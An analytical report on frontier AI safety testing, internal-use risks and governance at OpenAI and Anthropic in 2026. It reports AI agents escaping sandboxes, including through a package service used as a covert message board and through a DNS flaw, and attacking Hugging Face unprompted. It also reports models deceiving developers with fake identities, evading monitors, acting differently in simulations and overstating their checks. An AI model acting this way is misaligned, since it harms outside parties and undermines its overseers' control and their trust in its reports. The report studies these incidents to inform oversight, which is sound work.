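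A simple success rate can hide cases where an agent exceeds its authority. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks and meets an obstacle in 100 of them. It has permission to work around 90 of the obstacles but not the other 10. A cautious agent that stops at half the obstacles of each kind finishes 950 tasks, five of them by exceeding its authority. A bolder agent that never stops finishes all 1,000, ten of them by exceeding its authority. The success rate rises from 95% to 100%, and the five extra violations count as successes.

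An agent that could tell the two kinds of obstacle apart would avoid the trade-off, finishing 990 tasks with no violations. OpenAI was already advertising something like this judgement when it launched GPT-6 Astra, saying that the model fills in routine gaps by itself but waits for the user on consequential decisions. Staying within scope is therefore part of a good product as well as a safety requirement.

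Dishonesty does more damage to the tests themselves. If an agent falsely says it checked its work, users who believe the claim will give the agent a good rating. Any readiness test that relies on users' impressions then overstates how good the model is, so testers have to inspect what the agent did.

Whether such faults are hazards depends on where the agent is working. An agent that deletes a customer's files without asking is a bad product, but one that breaks into another organisation's computers harms people who never chose to use it. OpenAI's models had already broken into computers at Hugging Face and elsewhere over the summer.

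OpenAI and AISI also reported different results for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI used for comparison. OpenAI had found it better at staying within its authorised scope than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers.

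Both results could be right, since routine coding work may give an agent little reason to attack anyone. AISI's result is also hard to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it had described as real. A comparison with the previous model shows only whether the new one behaves worse. If GPT-6 Astra was already unsafe in some situations, its successor could behave no worse and still be unsafe.

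Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model but that no private company should make such a decision alone. He points out that scrapping it just before the conference would hurt, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The case is evidence that a developer can turn down a more capable product because of safety tests. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of its own interests, because another break-in after that summer could have harmed it more than a missed launch.

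Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders also can't tell whether the model failed a fixed standard or whether executives weighed its faults against its strengths and decided against it. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, notes that the Journal's report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, so it rejected this version but kept the underlying model.

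### From months to days

In both cases, tests produced a warning before anyone had to act on it. A fixed launch date can leave testers too little time to get such a warning. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of the original GPT-4o for severe hazards into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees who spoke anonymously said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

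That report is good evidence that the release date put pressure on the tests, but it doesn't show that a second week of testing would have revealed anything. The absence of any known catastrophe from GPT-4o is weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because the outcome would probably have been the same after a careless assessment.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test models, compared with several months before. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that the work lasted six months and that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two. Some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week.

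OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The reply is plausible but incomplete. Suppose that testing a model takes 60 days, 40 for standard tests and 20 for experts to look for new problems. If automation cuts the standard tests to 2 days, the company can finish in 22 days without reducing the experts' time. But if it allows only 7 days, the experts have 5 days instead of 20. The newspaper reports only the total time, not how much of it was spent looking for new problems, so we can't tell from its figures whether OpenAI lost anything important. GPT-4's testing time is also a high baseline, because its testers had to invent many of their methods as they went.

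The tester's story about GPT-4 is the most worrying part of the report. Automation can repeat a known test quickly, but it helps much less with a danger that nobody has thought to test for. The sycophantic update a few weeks later was a smaller example, because OpenAI's automated tests missed the problem and people sensed it.

OpenAI's framework, which came out four days after the newspaper's report, says that OpenAI can release better models "more often than ever" and needs automated tests that keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them. If a model stays below the warning levels on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may clear it without a deep dive, so the slow search for unknown problems doesn't have to happen before every launch.

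### Why a short hazard test looks reassuring

Lack of time affects the two kinds of test differently. Cutting an A/B test from 10,000 comparisons to 2,500 raises its typical error from half a percentage point to one point. The result is still as likely to be too low as too high, and readers can see the loss of precision in the error estimate.

A hazard test is meant to find the most that a model can do, so cutting it short tends to lower the result. Suppose that each way of setting up the model gives a score between 40 and 80, with every score equally likely, and that the warning level is 75. Testers with time for only three set-ups have a 67% chance of never seeing a score of 75 or more. With 20 set-ups, the chance falls to 7%. The committee might not realize that a score is low because the testers were rushed.

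A real test is less random than this, because good testers try the most promising set-ups first and may learn more from three careful attempts than from 20 careless ones. But the error still favours the launch, so the people who set the launch date should not also decide when hazard testing is finished.

### Testing time in late 2026

OpenAI still works from the 2025 framework, which it described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Safety work has since delayed the company's schedule. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while staff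 ran smaller experiments and gathered more evidence that the models would behave safely.

Those were delays to training. The August statement doesn't say how long testers get with a finished model, so it neither confirms nor answers the 2025 complaints.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. OpenAI can test one model while it trains or releases another, so these close dates don't prove that testing was short. But such frequent releases make automated testing hard to avoid, and OpenAI says it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks on it.

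The public record doesn't show whether experts had more time to explore a model in late 2026 than in April 2025. Developers could publish how many days testers had with the final version and on which day they made their last serious discovery. A team still finding serious problems on its last day probably needs more time. If the GPT-4 testers had stopped after a month, they would have missed dangerous abilities that took two months to find.

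## Assessing hazards before release: training and internal use

Testing before a launch can come too late, however much time testers get, because the company may have been training, testing and using the model for months before the launch review.

### Harm that comes before the launch

A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist. Suppose the chance of a successful theft is 0.1% a day, and a model spends 120 days on the company's servers before its launch review. By the time of the review, there is an 11% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰) that someone has stolen the model. If so, withholding it from the market would not protect anyone from the thief.

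Testing is also risky because hazard testers weaken a model's safeguards and give it powerful tools. If the model then does something nobody intended, there may be little to stop it.

A model can also do harm through later models. Developers now use AI to write code and run experiments, so an unreleased model may help train its successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, covers the risk that a model used in this way could interfere with its successors' training and with "the evidence used to assess their safety". Launch reviewers rely on that evidence, so they would have trouble detecting the interference.

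Research can also involve heavier use of a model than any customer would pay for. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, lists this among the company's reasons for strict controls on research. OpenAI's example was the team of 10,000 AI agents it used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

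### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents wrote files to an internal software package service, using it as a message board, and also reached the internet through it. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The package service failed on July 4, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day.

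OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no launch review would have covered it. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been if released with those safeguards.

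Other developers have had similar accidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

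If developers gave up such tests, they would not know what their models can do. They could instead assess each test before running it, much as the FDA examines the plan for a drug's first human trial before anyone takes the drug. The assessor would ask whether that particular model could escape that particular sandbox. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets resembling software in OpenAI's internal systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one. OpenAI has other barriers behind that software, but the new model may still be able to escape a sandbox that contained its predecessor.

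Containment failed again on September 20, though less seriously. An agent doing a training exercise exploited a flaw in how DNS, the internet's address system, was set up to send questions to an outside chatbot. Automated monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August OpenAI had described a stricter procedure for its most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

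The company now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control only helps once someone has decided to give the order, and that decision may be what took so long in September.

### Astra, from first warning to release

While OpenAI was dealing with the break-in, it was preparing GPT-6 Astra, which had not been involved. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

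OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. It also extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests. Tightening controls before it had proof of danger was a good way to handle uncertainty.

On August 18 OpenAI set out its measures for pacing development. It required stronger sandboxes for any work that ran model-written code, and redesigned its networks so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. Automated detectors now monitored the model's internal activity as it produced each token, and passed suspicious cases to slower, more thorough investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Many Astra jobs did not yet meet the new standard, and safety research was to resume first.

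Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at the Critical level. But OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The company held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest, for future versions of Astra, on August 28.

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. In one test, experts set it to attack a widely used web browser without suggesting how. After 29 hours it succeeded against a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. However, Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

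OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In tests of jailbreaks aimed at hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also added classifiers and monitoring as a backup to the refusals.

### What became of the instruction to halt

For cybersecurity at the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI does not seem to have ever halted all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards.

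This could be consistent with the framework if the instruction applies only after OpenAI decides that a model is at the Critical level. OpenAI announced that decision on September 1, when it already considered the safeguards good enough for release. Alternatively, the framework may require only a specification, and OpenAI had one, or most of one, by early August. Either way, a company that writes its safeguards before it confirms the rating never has to stop. That may be a reasonable policy, since a complete halt would also have stopped safety research on Astra. But most readers would take "halt further development" to mean something much stricter.

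For work inside the company, OpenAI required encrypted copies of Astra, tighter access, and monitoring of every job in which the model used tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before employees could use it. A period of restricted use followed. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

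OpenAI's announcements give no measurable standard for the Critical level, such as the share of attacks that safeguards must stop. The company concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", wording that repeats the framework's general test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it hardly mentioned how much assurance safeguards must provide.

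The announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 also don't identify who set the requirements. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company released Astra two weeks later under the old version. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December.

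Standards bodies usually set safety limits for toasters before a particular maker has a launch date. OpenAI worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs in the weeks before it released one, Astra. Even if every safeguard was sound, outsiders cannot tell whether the company set the standard first and then checked Astra against it, or chose one that Astra could meet in time.

Developers also have little guidance on when it is safe to end a pause. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI found that a new model built for long tasks kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, where previous models would have stopped and returned to the user. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* recounts how the company withdrew the model from internal use and restored access weeks later. The post's author searched the literature for a standard for resuming safely and mostly found phrases such as "reduced to an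 acceptable level". The exception was the research organisation RAND's graded security levels for protecting model weights.

### Reports that follow the calendar

Anthropic has done more to separate its hazard assessments from launches. Under the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a new product. Each report covers the models available to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication.

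It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use if they could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because they might act against the company's intentions in important work or because they could automate research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically.

If Anthropic published reports only on a fixed schedule, a new internal model could go unreported for months. For example, a report published on July 1 might cover the models in use on June 1. A model that staff start using on June 2 might then not appear in a report until January 1, seven months later. Anthropic must therefore also publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analysed.

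The 30 days run from the determination, not from the first day of use, so the public might learn of the risk long after the company started using the model. The duty also doesn't cover weapons risks. A model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but no better at AI research would not trigger the duty while it stayed inside the company, even though someone could steal the model.

Because a Risk Report is not tied to a launch date, the staff who draft it can describe a problem without delaying anyone's product, which should make it easier to be candid. The drawback is that a report can also cover decisions that Anthropic has already carried out. If staff began using a risky model between reports, Anthropic must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If it does not, Anthropic would have to reverse the decision, which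 is usually harder than preventing it.

### Withholding a model and delaying the next one

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos from general release was still a launch decision, about a model it had already trained. It protected the public from criminals who would have signed up as customers, but not from theft of the model or from what the model might do while Anthropic used it internally. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra had the same limit.

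Anthropic's next step came much earlier in a model's development. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that smaller-scale research would continue.

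The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay's value therefore depends mostly on how Anthropic uses the time. Security improvements are worth more if the company makes them before it has a model worth stealing.

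As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable. This should slow research only slightly. Suppose existing models make research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. Waiting 14 days loses 14 × 0.3 = 4.2 days of unaided research, which researchers using the new model could make up in about two days.

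Two weeks may not be enough to find a serious flaw, though. If testers have a 5% chance of finding one on any given day, as in the earlier example, they have only a 51% chance of finding it within 14 days. A fixed wait also gives assessors time to look but doesn't require the model to pass a test, so they need the power to extend the wait if they find something or haven't finished.

### What the law requires

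California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, covers unreleased models. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

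This law requires disclosure more than safety. It sets no maximum level of risk, and the developer doesn't need the state's permission before its employees start using a model. These rules apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured, or if the incident amounts to a catastrophe in some other way. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging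 Face, which happened during a hacking test and caused no known injuries.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points, such as after certain amounts of training. They also promise to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they have until the model goes on the market to complete a full assessment.

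Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. It is unclear how far the Act applies to models used only inside a company. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that never goes on sale may fall under that exception. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and said that its main framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements.

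### The company as its own customer

Assessing hazards earlier removes the pressure of a product launch, but the company still has an interest in a convenient answer. A new model can speed up the company's own research, so its researchers usually want it for much the same reasons as customers do. Precautions can also slow that research. OpenAI said that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

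Some of these arrangements remove more pressure than others. Anthropic's pretraining delay came before there was a model to use or sell, which is as close as a developer can get to considering hazards alone. OpenAI's alignment tests before internal use come later, when researchers are waiting for the model, but they can still block that use. The Astra rating had the least protection from commercial pressure, because OpenAI was judging a nearly finished product that it released two days after confirming the result.

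OpenAI has since described a more regular system in which, according to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The first review matters because a model that passes it leaves its sandbox and gains access to the internet, employees' messages and the company's source code. In September OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

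If OpenAI makes that a firm requirement, its assessors will evaluate a model's hazards several times before the product has a launch date. The reviews would work like clinical holds only if missing evidence were enough to keep a model at its current stage. OpenAI already applies that principle to its most serious alarms, where staff must stop work unless they can show that nothing is wrong.

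## Who decides under the published frameworks

To hold a model at its current stage, someone needs the authority to refuse the next one. Frontier safety frameworks mostly describe dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and cover authority in a page or two. Those pages matter because tests often leave room for doubt, and whoever makes the decision also chooses how to handle that doubt. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

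### OpenAI's chief executive has the last word

Under OpenAI's framework, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. The framework doesn't specify which staff do this or which part of the company they should work in. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent that harm and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

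These judgements are only advice. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designate, makes every final decision, including whether to launch and whether to accept the residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for a year, so someone who objects to a launch late in their term will soon depend on Leadership for reappointment.

Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This rule is reasonable, because a committee of busy people could otherwise block an urgent fix by failing to meet. But it puts the hazard assessors at a disadvantage by default, since OpenAI's chief executive can go ahead while they are still waiting for information. The FDA, by contrast, can delay a drug trial because information is missing. A rule that let the chief executive bypass the group only to tighten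 safeguards would deal with emergencies just as well.

The advisers cannot veto the release of a "High" capability model. The framework bans releasing such a model without sufficient safeguards, and the advisers assess whether the safeguards are sufficient. But leadership can reject their recommendations, so the chief executive's opinion of the safeguards prevails in a disagreement.

Under the framework, the group reviews the safeguards and can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or different launch conditions. The framework does not list recommending that the launch simply be abandoned as an option. The group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating the risk of severe harm.

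The problem with the instruction is that it asks advisers to consider disruption before the decision maker has seen their finding. Advisers do need to keep their recommendations proportionate, because those who demanded a three-month delay over a flaw that a new classifier could fix in a day would soon lose their influence, deservedly. But suppose they think a new classifier has an 85% chance of fixing a problem, and that two more weeks of work would raise the chance to 95%. If they consider 85% enough and recommend only the classifier, the chief executive may never learn that the company gave up ten percentage points in the chance of a fix to save two weeks. The advisers could instead report both figures and let the chief executive choose openly.

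OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore probably have to explain why to the staff. This restrains the company because its researchers can easily find work elsewhere, but only if employees ask for the summary.

### What OpenAI's board can undo

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can reverse a decision or order a different one. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. According to the foundation, the committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and its newest member is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated AI models for the US government.

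OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. These commitments let the committee halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. They also require the directors of the for-profit company to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues.

This is the closest OpenAI comes to a separate decision, but the framework does not require the committee to approve a launch in advance. The committee has to learn of a problem, ask about it and object while the company is preparing to release the model, because acting after the launch may be too late.

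The committee isn't wholly free of commercial interests either. The foundation holds "a significant equity stake" in the company, so it gains when the company's value rises. It would spend the money on charity, which makes the interest less troubling than a personal shareholding, but people who run charities also want more money to give away. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the company's.

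### Two newer OpenAI documents

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. It adds little about who decides, but it covers smaller disasters than the older framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

The document commits OpenAI to withholding a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It doesn't identify the person who decides what is acceptable, and refers readers to an appendix of the older framework for how the company makes deployment decisions. It does require the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the European code, to oversee these risks for EU purposes.

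California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the state's law. OpenAI designates the May document as that framework, but its detailed rules about the chief executive, the advisers and the board are in the other document, so it is unclear whether breaking those rules would break the law. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents, and describes its main policy as voluntary.

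A more important change came in September, in OpenAI's guidelines on safety documentation for frontier training runs. Under the guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety argument, and each should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (凤凰网, 2026). These managers include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

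This would give a safety official the authority to stop training. The other two vetoes probably add less, because people who run research usually want the training to go ahead. Suppose the head of safety would veto 60% of unsafe runs and the two research leaders would veto 10% each, all independently. Together they would stop about 68%, only eight percentage points more than the head of safety alone.

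Accountability may also make the research leaders more careful. 凤凰网 reports that the managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety argument and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. This is one way to address the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, that people neglect work nobody rewards. It works best for visible failures, such as a model escaping its sandbox, because a careless assessment that causes no incident could still earn a good review.

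OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them. The guidelines cover training runs, so they don't give the head of safety a veto over launches. It is also unclear whether the chief executive could overrule a veto.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

A safety veto is weaker if the person who holds it reports to someone who runs research. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over from the departing head of safety, Johannes Heidecke. Stan (2026) described this in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* as the latest in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. By August OpenAI was calling Saachi Jain its head of safety, but public reports don't make clear how independent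 Jain is of the research leadership.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, records that OpenAI set up the team and the Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its framework in December 2023.

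OpenAI had also recently treated leading the team as an important job. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the post in February, then moved after about five months to studying the implications of self-improving AI. Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. TNW adds that nobody appears to have lost a job.

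An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW published the denial, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before running the story, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

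Both accounts describe specialists who lead separate areas of risk, and they agree that those areas are assigned to people in existing teams. They differ on whether the result is still a team.

There is a reasonable case for putting risk staff inside research and product teams. The people who build a model are often the first to learn what it can do, and they can fix a problem while it is still easy to fix. A central team may file warnings that no engineer acts on. TNW points out that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to engineers for this reason. Coding tests and hacking tests also overlap, which is another reason to keep risk staff close to these teams.

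The main danger is that a specialist's manager may want the launch to go ahead. Who sets the specialist's pay, deadlines and chances of promotion matters much more than where the specialist sits. A biologist can work beside the product engineers all day and still write an unwelcome report if Jain controls those things, but a place on Jain's organisation chart offers little protection if a product manager controls them. OpenAI's statement addresses part of this concern but doesn't cover pay or deadlines.

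Dividing the work by subject creates another problem, because some hazards come from combinations of capabilities. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without human direction might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. The cyber specialist might find the hacking ability acceptable on its own, and a colleague might find the autonomy acceptable on its own. The Safety Advisory Group could consider the two together, but it depends mostly on the reports it receives.

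OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, after the reorganisation, so the company could still restrain a model. But this doesn't settle the matter, because nobody outside the company knows who made the decision, and staff may have done much of the groundwork before the reorganisation. OpenAI called the changes streamlining, and TNW notes that they came ahead of an expected stock market listing, which gives a company a reason to look lean.

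The framework did little to prevent the change, because its 2025 version gives the Preparedness team no role in the decision process. OpenAI could therefore move the testers without amending the framework. To protect separate evidence, a framework would have to name the team that produces it and whom that team reports to, and commit the company to announcing any change in advance.

### Anthropic needs two signatures

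Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Everything then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or deployment plans that follow from it.

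After approving a report, they share it and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisers, because a report appears to need approval from both the officer and the chief executive. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and so can object before a customer is waiting.

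A second signature helps only if the second person sometimes disagrees with the first. If the chief executive would reject half of all unsafe plans, adding an officer who independently rejected half would raise the share rejected to 75%. The share would stay at 50% if the officer always agreed with the chief executive.

The policy doesn't name the officer, specify who appoints or dismisses them, or exclude people who hold another senior post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer.

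A chief scientist who is also the scaling officer understands the tests, hears about training plans early and has enough standing to refuse a chief executive. A junior compliance officer might have none of these advantages. But a chief scientist is also responsible for the research that the scaling officer may have to stop, and a co-founder's fortune usually depends on the success of the company whose models need approval. Under OSHA's old policy for testing laboratories, a senior employee's large financial interest in a manufacturer created a presumption of improper pressure.

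The officer has several other duties that would be easier to defend if different people held them. The officer proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive, interprets the policy, and receives reports that someone has broken it. Staff can instead take a report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and a complaint about the officer must reach a member of the board. At least 200 employees also see each Risk Report without redactions, so many people could notice a bad decision.

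The board approves policy changes after consulting the Trust, which has no veto over them. One important change came in July, when Anthropic clarified when AI counts as having dramatically accelerated AI research. A model would not cross that part of the threshold if AI tools were speeding up research a great deal but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic argued that progress might well stay steady in those circumstances rather than turn into runaway self-improvement. The argument is reasonable, but the two executives who apply the threshold were also responsible for proposing the change.

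Judgement matters more at Anthropic than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 moved away from such commitments in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, Karnofsky (2026) expected it to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones.

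A rule helps someone who wants to stop a launch, even if the developer can revise it. Under the old policy, an employee could point to the missing safeguards and the promise to pause. Anyone who wanted to continue would first have had to change the policy publicly. Now the employee has to persuade two executives that the risk outweighs the benefits.

### When a rival's model changes the answer

Both companies' frameworks openly account for competition through marginal risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in one area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

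Requiring a public announcement is useful because anyone, including the rival, can then dispute OpenAI's account. But OpenAI's advisers also consider other companies' models whenever they find safeguards sufficient, since the "baseline risk from other deployments" is one of four things on which they base that finding. They could therefore accept a weaker safeguard partly because a rival already sells a similar model, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard.

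Anthropic bases its approach on a collective action problem. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it promises to do alone.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions.

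Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic could still pause, and it says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the promises don't cover.

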